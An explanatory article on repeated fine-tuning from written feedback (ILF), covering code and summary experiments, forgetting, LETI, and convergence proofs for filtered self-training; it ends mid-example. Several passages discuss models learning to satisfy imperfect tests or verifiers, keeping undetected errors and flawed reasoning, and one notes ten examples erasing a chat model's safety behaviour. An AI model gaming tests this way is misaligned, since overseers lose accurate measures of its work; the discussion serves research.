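# Repeating feedback-based fine-tuning of a language model: convergence, diminishing returns and overfitting to the tests

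## What is the feedback loop, and what does one round achieve?

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) improves a language model through written criticism of its mistakes. People read outputs that the model got wrong and explain what is wrong with them. A model then rewrites each output using the criticism. A check, such as a set of software tests, removes the rewrites that still fail, and the original model trains on the rest. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tried this on short computer programs in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) combined that experiment with a larger one on text summaries.

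Both papers suggest repeating the procedure, with people criticising the new mistakes the improved model makes. Each pass is a round. There is decent evidence that the first round helps, but whether a fifth or a tenth would still help depends on the details of what happens in a round.

Written feedback can also help without any training. If someone tells a chatbot to divide by 2 instead of 4, it may give a better answer, but the model doesn't change. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the many uses of such feedback, treats whether the effect persists in the model as the key distinction between methods. ILF changes the model's weights, so after training the model should make fewer mistakes on its first attempt, without anyone supplying feedback.

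### Sampling, unit tests and pass@k

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To generate a program, a user gives the model a description of the task and samples from it, which means drawing tokens from those probabilities one after another. Sampling involves chance, so the same description gives different programs on different attempts. The temperature setting controls how much they differ. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of chosen examples. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the example outputs more probable, in the hope that the change carries over to tasks outside the set.

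A unit test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex models, scored programs this way when most benchmarks measured how closely a program's text matched a reference solution. Unit tests were a clear improvement because two correct programs can look nothing alike, but a program that passes them can still fail on inputs they don't cover.

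The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests of a task. One could draw exactly k programs and look, but the result would jump around from draw to draw. The Codex team instead drew a larger number n, counted the c programs that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-program selections that contain nothing but failures. If 3 programs out of 30 pass, then pass@1 is 10%, while pass@10 is about 72%. The average over all tasks is the model's score on the benchmark. Pass@1 shows how dependable a single attempt is. Pass@10 is closer to a measure of what the model can manage when someone else picks out the good attempt.

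### One round, step by step

Chen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small task, writing a Python function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The task description includes one example, in which the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7 gives 37.

1. The model samples programs for the task. Suppose one of them sorts the list and adds up the first three entries.
2. The unit tests run on every sample, and only the programs that fail go forward. The sorting program gets the example right (7 + 10 + 20 = 37), but a zero or a negative number throws it off. Given −5, 1, 2, 3 it returns −2, where the right answer is 6.
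3. A person writes feedback on the failed program. In this case: the code sums the smallest three numbers, not the smallest three positive numbers, and needs to disregard negatives and 0.
4. A second model, the refinement model, receives the task, the failed program and the feedback, and writes a repaired version, or refinement. Here the repair is one extra line, which drops every entry that is not above zero before the sorting starts.
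5. The tests run again, this time as a filter on the refinements. Those that fail go in the bin.
6. The original model fine-tunes on the refinements that passed.

In step 6 the training input is the task description alone, and the target is the repaired program. The failed attempt and the criticism have both dropped out by then. So the model that trains in step 6 gets no practice at repairing anything; it sees a right answer to a task that it used to get wrong. (Chen and colleagues also justify the procedure mathematically, as a way of moving the model towards a distribution that favours high-quality outputs.)

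The feedback loop depends heavily on what the tests cover. In the example, the faulty program passes the one test that appears in the prompt. If none of the other tests had included a zero or a negative number, the program would have counted as correct in step 2 and nobody would have criticised it.

### The experiment on MBPP

The code experiment dates from 2023, and the journal version appeared in 2024. It used CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, which was small even for 2023. The model was pre-trained on general text, then on code, then on Python. The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 exercises for entry-level programmers, each with a description, a reference solution and three unit tests. Because the descriptions are sometimes ambiguous, Chen and colleagues included one of the three tests in the prompt and withheld the other two.

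The team first sampled 30 programs per task. At least one program passed for about two thirds of the tasks, which left about 321 on which the model had failed every time. For each of these, annotators from the data-labelling company Surge AI saw up to ten failed programs, picked one that looked easy to correct, and wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to fix it, without quoting whole lines of code. They then repaired the program themselves with as few edits as possible. If every program needed extensive correction, they could skip the task. The team kept an annotation only if the repair passed all the tests, the feedback was right on a manual check, and the repair stayed close to the original text. This left 195 annotated samples, so a fair number of failures, presumably the messier ones, were excluded before training began.

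ILF needs human repairs only if the refinement model must first be trained to repair programs, as CodeGen-Mono had to be. Given the feedback and one worked example in its prompt, it repaired programs with a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@10 of 13.8%. When each program was paired with feedback on a different program, those figures fell to 0.4% and 4.0%, so the model was making some use of the feedback's content. The team therefore fine-tuned a separate copy of CodeGen-Mono on human repairs for 44 tasks. On 128 further tasks, this refinement model reached a pass@1 of 19% and a pass@10 of 47%, and for 61% of them at least one refinement passed the tests. The team picked one passing refinement at random for each of those tasks, and the resulting 78 programs were the entire training set for the final model.

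They tested the result on 100 other MBPP tasks, this time including ones the original model could already solve. The comparison models trained on programs for the same tasks as the ILF model.

| What CodeGen-Mono trained on | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (the untrained model) | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF, fine-tuned refinement model | 36% | 68% |
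| ILF, GPT-3.5 as refinement model | 34% | 68% |
| ILF, GPT-4 as refinement model | 32% | 65% |
| InstructGPT feedback and repairs, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT feedback and repairs, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

A gain of ten points in pass@1 from 78 short programs is large, but the rest of the ranking is less certain. Chen and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, and with 100 test tasks the standard error on a single pass rate could be nearly five points. ILF's lead over human repairs, 36% against 33%, is therefore weak evidence that ILF is better. The comparison is also not quite like-for-like, because the ILF model benefited indirectly from the 44 extra human repairs used to train the refinement model. It is safer to conclude that machine-written refinements did about as well as human ones. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rows support this, since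 the choice of refinement model made little difference as long as people wrote the feedback.

Training on MBPP's own solutions slightly lowered pass@1, even though they are correct programs for the same tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect that these solutions are too unlike what CodeGen-Mono would generate itself. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, and found more high-perplexity programs among MBPP's solutions than among the human or machine repairs. A repair keeps most of the model's own code and changes the faulty part, so training has to change the weights less. This is plausible, but the three perplexity distributions look similar overall and nobody tested the explanation directly.

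When InstructGPT (OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a 2022 model) replaced the human critics and wrote both the feedback and the repairs, CodeGen-Mono did no better than before, or did worse. In a sample of 50 pieces of feedback from each source, human feedback addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. Some of InstructGPT's comments were irrelevant, and some just praised programs that had failed their tests. Even with InstructGPT feedback on as many as 200 tasks, and training only on repairs that passed the tests, pass rates rose modestly and stayed below those of the ILF model. So repairs that pass the same tests can differ in how much a model gains from training on them. The result is dated as evidence about model-written feedback in general, and Chen and colleagues themselves expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

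Human feedback is expensive, though. On average, annotators earned $23 and spent 27 minutes per sample, covering both feedback and repair. Chen and colleagues count 122 pieces of feedback behind the final model: 44 for training the refinement model and 78 for the refinements that passed. This excludes 50 tasks on which people wrote feedback but no refinement passed. At those average rates, all 172 would take roughly $4,000 and 77 hours of work. Feedback without the repair should be cheaper, but each new round needs new feedback because the model has new failures.

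### ILF beside filtered self-training, and how a second round would start

In filtered self-training, a simpler family of methods related to ILF, a model samples outputs, a filter accepts some of them, and the model trains on those. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a plain version called ReST-EM to mathematics and coding problems, with no human feedback. If every sample for a task fails, that task adds nothing to the round's training data. ILF starts from those tasks and adds written feedback that explains the fault, which the refinement model turns into a program that the original model had not produced in 30 attempts. The self-training method closest to ILF is *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), which shows the model the correct answer to a problem it got wrong and has it write reasoning that leads there. This is far cheaper than hiring critics, but it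 encourages the model to work backwards from the answer, and in preliminary experiments Singh and colleagues found that it produced many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning.

Like the plain version, ILF learns only from successes. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats training on accepted revisions as a special case of a broader method. Its preferred variant weights each revision by how much better or worse it scored than the model's average first attempt. A failed revision then pushes the model away from that output, and a success on a task the model already handles well counts for little. In the paper's experiments, training on accepted revisions alone did worse than methods that use this kind of comparison.

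The post *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* explains that in a second round of ILF, the newly fine-tuned model would write the next batch of programs and people would criticise its failures. The next fine-tuning can start from the previous round's model, which is continued fine-tuning, or from the original model, which is restarted fine-tuning. In restarted fine-tuning, the latest model serves only to produce the data. Singh and colleagues restart to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, whereas ReST, the method they adapted, continues. What the model learned in round one is lost in continued fine-tuning if later training overwrites it, and in restarted fine-tuning if the new training data no longer contain it.

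This choice did not arise in the code experiment, which ran for only one round. Chen and colleagues tried further rounds only on summarisation. A second round on the same MBPP tasks would have started with the 50 tasks for which no refinement had passed, plus any of the other 78 that the new model still failed. These tasks would probably have been harder, since the refinement model's pass rate fell as the number of bugs in the feedback rose.

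## What happened when training on written feedback was repeated?

The direct test of repeated ILF used summaries of Reddit posts and ran for up to three rounds, with only 100 refinements in each. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) first published it in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* and called the results initial and promising. Chen and colleagues included it in an appendix to the 2024 paper. Only one of the test's five comparisons shows a clear benefit from repetition, and the winning model's training departed from the ILF procedure.

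Later methods repeat the training for longer, using error messages or another model's comments instead of human criticism. Their gains also lasted longer, though it's debatable how much this applies to ILF.

### Three rounds on Reddit summaries

The team trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters to summarise posts in at most 48 tokens. Summaries have no unit tests, so the procedure differed from the code version. The team treated every first draft as improvable, and annotators spent about three minutes on each, describing its most important shortcoming. FeedME (OpenAI's text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions) then wrote five refinements of each draft. To choose one, the team asked FeedME, in five wordings, whether each refinement incorporated the feedback, and added the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes" to the training set.

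In the first round, FeedME wrote both the draft summaries and the refinements. In the second and third rounds, the latest fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote drafts for 100 new posts per round, people criticised them, and FeedME still wrote the refinements. Chen and colleagues would have preferred the trained model to refine its own summaries, but GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions.

A model may improve simply because it trains on more examples. The team therefore trained each comparison model on the same number of refinements, all from round one. Human evaluators compared the two models' summaries of 698 test posts, and ties counted as half a win.

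The team trained on several rounds of data in two ways. In the first, they kept fine-tuning the same model, 100 refinements at a time, as Scheurer and colleagues described ILF. In the second, they pooled the refinements from all rounds and fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on them in a single run.

| Model with later-round data | Rival with round-one data only | Win rate | Standard errors from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
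| Two rounds, continued | 200 refinements, continued | 53.2 ± 1.9% | 1.7 |
| Two rounds, continued | 200 refinements, from scratch | 49.4 ± 1.9% | −0.3 |
| Three rounds, continued | 300 refinements, from scratch | 50.9 ± 1.9% | 0.5 |
| Two rounds pooled, from scratch | 200 refinements, from scratch | 48.9 ± 1.9% | −0.6 |
| Three rounds pooled, from scratch | 300 refinements, from scratch | 55.6 ± 1.9% | 2.9 |

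The figures after the ± are standard errors. In the first comparison, both models trained in two steps, with the same settings and on the same posts. They differed only in whether the second hundred refinements came from criticism of the model's own new drafts or of FeedME's drafts. The win rate of 53.2% is weak evidence that the new feedback gave better data, since a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if there were no real difference.

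That hint disappears in the comparison with the model trained from scratch, which is the relevant comparison for anyone deciding whether to pay for a second round. Annotators could have criticised another hundred FeedME drafts at the start, without waiting for a new model, and the result would have been about as good.

Only the 55.6% win rate is clearly distinguishable from noise. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 0.3% of the time in a single comparison, and under 2% of the time in at least one of five. The result is still odd, because if later feedback gives better data, pooling two rounds should have helped somewhat, yet the win rate there was 48.9%. Chen and colleagues say they don't know why pooling didn't help.

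The winning model is also a hybrid, because continued models wrote the drafts for rounds two and three and training from scratch was used only at the end. In a proper test of restarted fine-tuning, the two-round model trained from scratch would have written the drafts for round three. Chen and colleagues planned to run that test.

The evidence in the last column that training from scratch beats continued fine-tuning is weaker than the evidence for the 55.6% itself. The two three-round models were never compared directly. Their win rates against the same opponent differ by 4.7 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points if the two results are independent.

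### Why the test was too small

The team tested repetition at a scale of 100 refinements, which is too few for ILF to show much effect even in a single round. In the main summarisation experiment, evaluators preferred the summaries of a model trained on 100 refinements to human-written ones 19.6% of the time. A model trained on 100 unrefined drafts scored the same, and FeedME, with no further training, scored 20.8%. With 5,000 examples, the model trained on refinements scored 31.3% and the one trained on unrefined drafts scored 27.3%.

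This also makes the flat results less surprising. The model that wrote the drafts for round two was no better at summarising than FeedME, which wrote the drafts for round one. FeedME also rewrote both sets, so there was little reason to expect the second batch of refinements to be much better than the first. A test with 5,000 refinements per round would be far more informative, but at the annotators' average speed, writing the feedback alone would take about 250 hours each time.

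The filter was weak as well. Its chosen refinement beat a random pick from the five only 56.0 ± 3.0% of the time, while the longest one won 65.0 ± 2.7% of the time. The filter also couldn't reject a whole batch, so the best of five went into the training set even if all five were poor. In a separate check, the chosen refinements dealt with the main point of the feedback in 57% of cases. Unit tests are a much stricter filter. The summary experiment can't show whether repetition would work better with a stricter filter or would mainly train a model to satisfy the tests.

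The standard errors are the size one would expect from the choice of 698 test posts alone. They don't cover how much the results could also have shifted with a different hundred training posts or a second training run on the same ones.

### Did the model forget the earlier feedback?

Chen and colleagues suggest that continued fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. On this account, the third round's data really were better, but training on them overwrote what the model had learned in the first two rounds. Pooling avoids the problem because the model trains on all the refinements together.

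This explains the three-round results but not the two-round ones, where pooling didn't help. The team also didn't measure forgetting directly. They had two versions of GPT-3 trained on the same 200 round-one refinements, one in two steps and the other all at once. Comparing them would have shown how much training in steps hurts performance when the data are identical, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

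The continued models may have learned less from each refinement than the models trained from scratch, without forgetting anything, because their learning rate was lower. The team chose the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the weights at each step, separately for each dataset size. The multiplier was 0.05 for 100 refinements, 0.1 for 200 and 0.2 for 300. The two-round continued model used the setting for 100 throughout, and the three-round one presumably did too. Forgetting and a low learning rate predict the same win rates, but the remedy for the first is to mix in old data and for the second to raise the rate.

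Later research on forgetting makes Chen and colleagues' suggestion more plausible but does not confirm it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, then measured its scores on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on outside examples lowered those scores substantially. Reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own graded outputs, reached similar performance on the new tasks and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged.

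The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had shifted. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

where p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to output y, p(y) is the probability after fine-tuning, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new model makes the original model's usual outputs unlikely. In a toy image-classification task this one quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models for 71%.

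They also tried the simplest form of filtered self-training, which is to train only on the model's own correct answers. The model forgot about as little as it did with full reinforcement learning, seemingly because it already gave those answers a reasonable probability, so training only has to adjust the probabilities of things it could already write.

ILF's effect on forgetting is harder to predict, because a second model writes the refinements. The refinements were more predictable to GPT-3 than the human summaries were, as one might expect of model-written text. Yet fine-tuning on them moved GPT-3 further, with a KL divergence of 0.60 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) against 0.12 for the human summaries, which surprised Scheurer and colleagues. If the rule in *RL's Razor* applies, ILF could cause more forgetting than its use of model-written text would suggest. But the rule concerns outputs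 on the training task, and Scheurer and colleagues measured the shift on text that the models generated with no prompt.

A bigger difference between the two cases is that Shenfeld and colleagues studied the loss of unrelated skills, whereas Chen and colleagues' explanation requires a model to lose earlier lessons about the same task. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the second case in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, with details such as a birthday, university and employer, and trained a small model from scratch on the biographies of half of them. The model then learned to answer questions about those people. When it next learned to answer the same kind of question about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

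Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had kept the facts but lost the ability to apply them to the questions, which they call spurious forgetting. At each stage of training, they took a copy of the model, retrained it briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% in copies taken early in training, and to 96% in copies taken at the end.

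The collapse was fast, so the small size of ILF's dataset, a hundred short summaries, doesn't rule out the forgetting explanation. Zheng and colleagues also found that training on ten examples, repeated ten times, took the safety score of a Llama 2 chat model from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals of harmful requests, also repeated ten times, brought it back to about 99%. However, their second batch of questions required the model to learn thousands of new facts, while a new round of ILF gives it more training in the same skill.

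If forgetting is the problem, it may be easy to fix. Replaying a fifth of the old data during the new training restored performance on the old questions. When no old data were available, freezing the model's lowest layers raised accuracy from 11% to 44%, compared with 22% for the best of the other techniques tested. Chen and colleagues didn't try it, but a team running ILF could keep the refinements from every round and mix some of them into the next round's training data. This would be less drastic than starting again from the original model.

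### LETI: many rounds with error messages

Human critics are the expensive part of ILF. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) could run many more rounds in *LETI* (Learning from Textual Interactions) because their feedback came from a Python interpreter, which reports a program's errors at almost no cost. They used two smaller versions of CodeGen-Mono, the model from ILF's code experiment, with 350 million and 2 billion parameters. The tasks again came from MBPP, with 374 for training and 500 for testing.

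In each round the model wrote 128 programs for every training task, nearly 48,000 in all. The interpreter ran them on the tests and returned an error message for each failure. The model then trained on all the programs, including the failures. Training on the failures teaches the model which kinds of code go with which errors. Each training text opened with a marker for good or bad, followed by any error message, the task and the program. Each round started from the previous round's model, and the team mixed some ordinary Python code into the training data to preserve the model's other skills. The team put the "good" marker at the start of the prompt to get a program from the finished model.

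| Model | Feedback | Pass@1 before | Highest pass@1 | Round of highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Error messages | 4.5% | 28.0% | 6 |
| 2 billion | Pass or fail only | 4.5% | 18.5% | 8 |
| 350 million | Error messages | 7.4% | 14.0% | 14 |
| 350 million | Pass or fail only | 7.4% | 10.8% | 11 |

Most of the long climb from 4.5% seems to have come from the model learning to write nothing but the program. Wang and colleagues ran the models' raw output, and 65% of what the larger model wrote wasn't valid Python. A standard clean-up rule, which for instance keeps only the first block of code, lifts the same model to 26.9% before any fine-tuning. With that rule in place throughout, LETI raised the score to 29.5% within two rounds. The raw scores therefore exaggerate how much stronger the case for repetition is here than in the summary experiment, as does picking each model's best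 round by its test score.

With the clean-up rule on, the number of test programs that failed because of an undefined name fell from 810 to 94, out of 8,000, while the number that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 3,835 to 4,376. An error message identifies an undefined name, but for a wrong answer it shows little more than that the test failed. Repetition removed most of the mistakes that the feedback could explain, and most of the remaining ones needed a critic who understands the task. ILF has such critics, so its gains might last longer, but nobody has run it on code for enough rounds to find out.

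The checker also shaped the results on another task. Wang and colleagues had the model pick out the participants in an event from a sentence and write them down as code. The checker, a hand-written program, accepted an answer only if every participant was right and none was missing. Over three rounds, the model's combined score for accuracy and completeness rose from 21.2 to 33.5. The pass rate closely tracked the share of listed participants that were correct, but hardly tracked the share of real participants that the model found. Wang and colleagues suspect that the way they wrote the checker caused this.

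LETI also offers some direct evidence about forgetting. When the team left out the ordinary Python code, the larger model's score on school maths problems, which it solved by writing programs, dropped from 40.0% to 32.2%, compared with 39.0% when the code was included. For the smaller model, leaving it out made no significant difference on MBPP itself. Repeated training damaged skills outside the training task but not the trained skill, which is the opposite of what the forgetting explanation for ILF requires. The comparison is imperfect, though, because LETI reused the same 374 tasks in every round, so the model kept practising the old ones, whereas ILF moved on to new posts each time.

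### Reinforcement learning with written criticism

By 2026 the rounds had become much shorter. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a batch of outputs, training adjusts its weights slightly based on their scores, and the updated model writes the next batch. Each update is in effect a very small round, so the training data always come from a recent version of the model.

Song and colleagues added written criticism to this process. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using comments from a Qwen3 model almost thirty times larger. The Llama model attempted a problem, received a comment and tried again. One version of the method, self-distillation, trains the model to give the improved second answer when it sees only the original question. This version is the closest of these methods to ILF, because the feedback influences the target answer but isn't included in the input. The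 other version, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the comments alongside the usual reinforcement learning.

| Accuracy on first attempts | Before training | Scores only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
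| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

These figures come from the end of training rather than the best-scoring point, so they are stronger evidence than LETI's peaks that the gains survive many small updates. They don't show how much further training would have added. The gains from criticism were very large on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, but only two to four points on maths. Some of the improvement may also come from the larger model's knowledge, conveyed through its comments. People reviewing a model's work could not count on that benefit if the model were already better than they are.

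The content of the criticism did matter. When Song and colleagues replaced each comment with a single sentence saying whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse, much as LETI did with pass or fail alone. It also mattered that the training targeted first attempts, because the model could learn to use criticism without getting better at answering without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts, with the comments in view, gave first-attempt scores close to those of training without any comments on most tasks, including 35.2% on Knights and Knaves. One puzzle, Binary Matrix, was an exception, at 95.0% against 12.5%.

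*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes a related approach, using interpreter messages such as runtime errors as feedback. Song and colleagues point out that such feedback is still available when someone uses the finished model, so the model has less need to learn to work without it.

Song and colleagues also tested repetition without further training. After feedback modelling, the learner could criticise its own answers, and they let it do so for up to five attempts at each problem. Accuracy rose at first and levelled off after a few attempts. Feedback modelling made the improvement larger but barely increased the number of useful attempts.

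In their analysis of self-distillation, Song and colleagues identify one way in which training itself can stall. Reinforcement learning usually judges each answer against the average of its group. Suppose that after seeing criticism, the model makes eight new attempts at a problem, each with a 95% chance of success. About two thirds of the time all eight succeed, so every answer is exactly average and the model learns nothing from the group, even if its first attempts, made without criticism, still fail. Song and colleagues therefore use the average first attempt for comparison, so that learning stops only when the model no longer needs the feedback. The change improved results on both tasks where they tested it.

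## Should the loop converge in theory, and to what?

Chen and colleagues justify ILF with a formula for an ideal model, and say that repeating the procedure continues to improve the actual model. Their derivation is a reasonable argument for a single round, but it doesn't show that further rounds help or that the process converges.

Under strict conditions, filtered self-training provably never lowers the pass rate, but a loop that met those conditions perfectly would finish after one round. The case for a second or third round therefore depends on how real training differs from this ideal. Theories that allow for some of these differences mostly predict that gains shrink as performance approaches a limit, which depends on the information available to the judge of the outputs.

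### From the ideal model to the actual training step

For each task t, ILF's ideal model gives a program x the probability

π*(x | t) = exp(βR(x, t)) / Z(t)

R is the reward, which in the code experiment is 1 if the program passes all the unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. The number β sets how strongly the ideal favours high rewards: at β = 0 all programs are equally likely, and at β = 5 a passing program is about 148 times as likely as a failing one. Z(t) is the sum of exp(βR) over all programs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective is to find the weights θ that minimise

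E_t [ KL( π*(· | t) ‖ π_θ(· | t) ) ]

where π_θ is the model and E_t is the average over tasks. This is the same KL divergence as before, with the ideal in place of the original model.

Taken literally, the ideal gives every passing program the same probability, however clumsy or long. Failing programs outnumber passing ones so heavily that β must be very large for programs sampled from the ideal to pass the tests reliably. In practice, the formula requires little more than always passing the tests.

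Minimising this divergence is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on programs drawn from the ideal distribution, but nobody can draw from it. Chen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which draws programs from another distribution q and corrects for the difference by weighting each one by π*(x | t) / q(x | t). If q produces a program twice as often as the ideal would, that program counts half as much. In ILF, q is the distribution of programs produced by the whole pipeline, from the failed program to the refinement that passes the tests.

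The biggest approximation concerns these weights. Computing q for one refinement would require adding up every failed program and every comment that could have led to it. Chen and colleagues instead assume that q is roughly constant across refinements because human feedback is of high quality. But high-quality feedback doesn't imply a constant q. If the refinement model writes one working repair twenty times as often as another, equal weights preserve the imbalance that the correct weights would cancel. Training then moves the model towards q, meaning whatever repairs the critics and the refinement model tend to produce, and not towards π*.

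There are other gaps between the objective and the training step:

- The objective averages over all tasks, but the code model trained on only 78 of the 664 in its part of MBPP. Nothing in the training step protects the tasks that the model could already solve.
- One refinement per task stands in for the whole distribution of good programs.
- Importance sampling can only reweight programs that q produces. If a good solution looks nothing like a repaired failure, it will hardly ever turn up.
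- Fine-tuning for a limited number of steps reduces the divergence but doesn't minimise it.

β, by contrast, makes no difference in the code experiment, because every refinement that survives the tests has the same reward. For summaries, where the scores vary, training on only the best refinement corresponds to letting β go to infinity.

Approximations like these are common in machine learning, and the first round of ILF did work, but they matter more when the procedure is repeated. The ideal π* stays the same from round to round, while q changes because each new model makes new mistakes and receives new comments. A convergence proof would have to show that fitting each new q brings the model closer to π*, and Chen and colleagues don't attempt one. Their argument doesn't rule out a loop in which round two makes the model better at one group of tasks and worse at another, and round three does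 the reverse. If the procedure worked exactly as described, there would also be no reason to repeat it, since a model that had minimised the objective would already match π* after round one.

### The proof that filtered self-training never gets worse

Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM, their version of filtered self-training, from expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. With a pass/fail filter the argument is short. Let P(θ) be the model's pass rate on a task, and let q be any distribution over programs that pass. Then

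log P(θ) ≥ −KL( q ‖ π_θ )

In the expectation step, the model writes programs and the filter keeps those that pass. This makes q the model's own distribution over passing programs, for which the two sides are equal. In the maximisation step, the model trains on q. This reduces the divergence and so raises the right-hand side, which the pass rate cannot fall below. For example, if a model passes 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.92. Training that reduces it to 0.5 guarantees a pass rate of at least 61%.

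The pass rate never falls from one round to the next and can't exceed 100%, so it must converge, but the proof doesn't show that the limit is 100%. With many tasks, the proof covers only an average pass rate across them, so individual tasks can get worse.

The guarantee also applies only to the training tasks, and only if each step is exact, which requires enough samples to represent q and training that reduces the divergence. It covers the pass rate as the filter measures it, so a false pass counts as a success in the proof. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that the training signal in such a loop depends on the verifier's decisions, whether or not they are correct, so the loop removes the errors that the verifier can detect and keeps the rest.

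ReST-EM doesn't quite meet the conditions, because it restarts fine-tuning each round and ends training when the reward on a separate validation set stops improving. The restarted model may therefore fit the latest data less well than the previous round's model did. If so, the inequality no longer rules out a decline.

ILF is further from the conditions, because its training programs come from the refinement model. For example, a model might solve a task 5% of the time in its own way, with a divergence of 20 between the refinements and the model. Training could halve the divergence to 10, which is real progress towards writing the refinements. But the inequality would then guarantee a pass rate of only e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%, so the pass rate could fall far below the original 5%. Chen and colleagues are right that their filter makes q better than the model at passing the tests, but the model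 only partly learns to imitate q.

### Why an ideal loop would finish after one round

Suppose a model can write only four programs for some task, and two of them pass the tests. The filter removes the two that fail, and training reproduces the remaining distribution exactly.

| Program | Passes? | Original model | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30% | 75% | 75% |
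| B | Yes | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| C | No | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| D | No | 20% | 0% | 0% |

In round two the filter accepts everything, so the model trains on its own unchanged distribution. In general, if v(x) is 1 for a passing program and 0 for a failing one, and P₀ is the original pass rate, round one gives

π₁(x) = π₀(x) v(x) / P₀

which is the original model conditioned on passing. Applying the same operation to π₁ changes nothing, because its pass rate is already 100%.

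Of all the distributions that always pass, this one is the closest to the original model in KL divergence, which is another reason to consider it the natural end point. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note this in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They also show that when reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, its target approaches this same distribution as the penalty shrinks to zero. A more elaborate training method therefore wouldn't change the ideal end point, though they argue that in practice reinforcement learning tends to settle on fewer of the passing answers.

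Repetition does more when the filter grades outputs instead of passing or failing them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which people pick a favourite from several outputs and the next model trains on the favourites. If people choose from a very large number of outputs each time, then after t rounds

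p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(t · r(x))

where r measures how much people like an output. Each round makes an output with one extra point of reward e times (about 2.7 times) as likely relative to its rival. Eventually only the outputs with the highest reward survive, in their original proportions. This is closer to the summary experiment, in which the filter picked the best-scoring of five refinements. But ten rounds have the same effect as a single run of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of 1/10, so in this idealised setting repetition is just one way of selecting harder.

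Ferbach and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay fixed, whereas Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that seeing the model's outputs changes what people like. The loop then has several possible end points, and an output with an early advantage can come to dominate. Mixing in enough reference data leaves only one end point.

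### Where later gains could come from

With a pass/fail filter, later rounds can improve the model only if training departs from the ideal case, most simply through imperfect fitting. If round one raises the pass rate from 40% to 60% rather than 100%, there is still room to improve in round two. Training for longer in round one might have had the same effect, although the new model also supplies fresh passing samples, which reduces the risk of memorising a few old ones.

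A subtler case arises when the model can't represent the filtered distribution. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified version of STaR on problems with several reasoning steps. Its smallest example has two steps with two possible results each. If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, it reaches the right answer 52% of the time: 36% by getting both steps right, and 16% by making two mistakes that cancel out. The filter checks only the final answer, so it keeps both kinds of solution. In the kept solutions, 69% of the steps are correct (36 out of 52), and that is the model's accuracy per step after round one.

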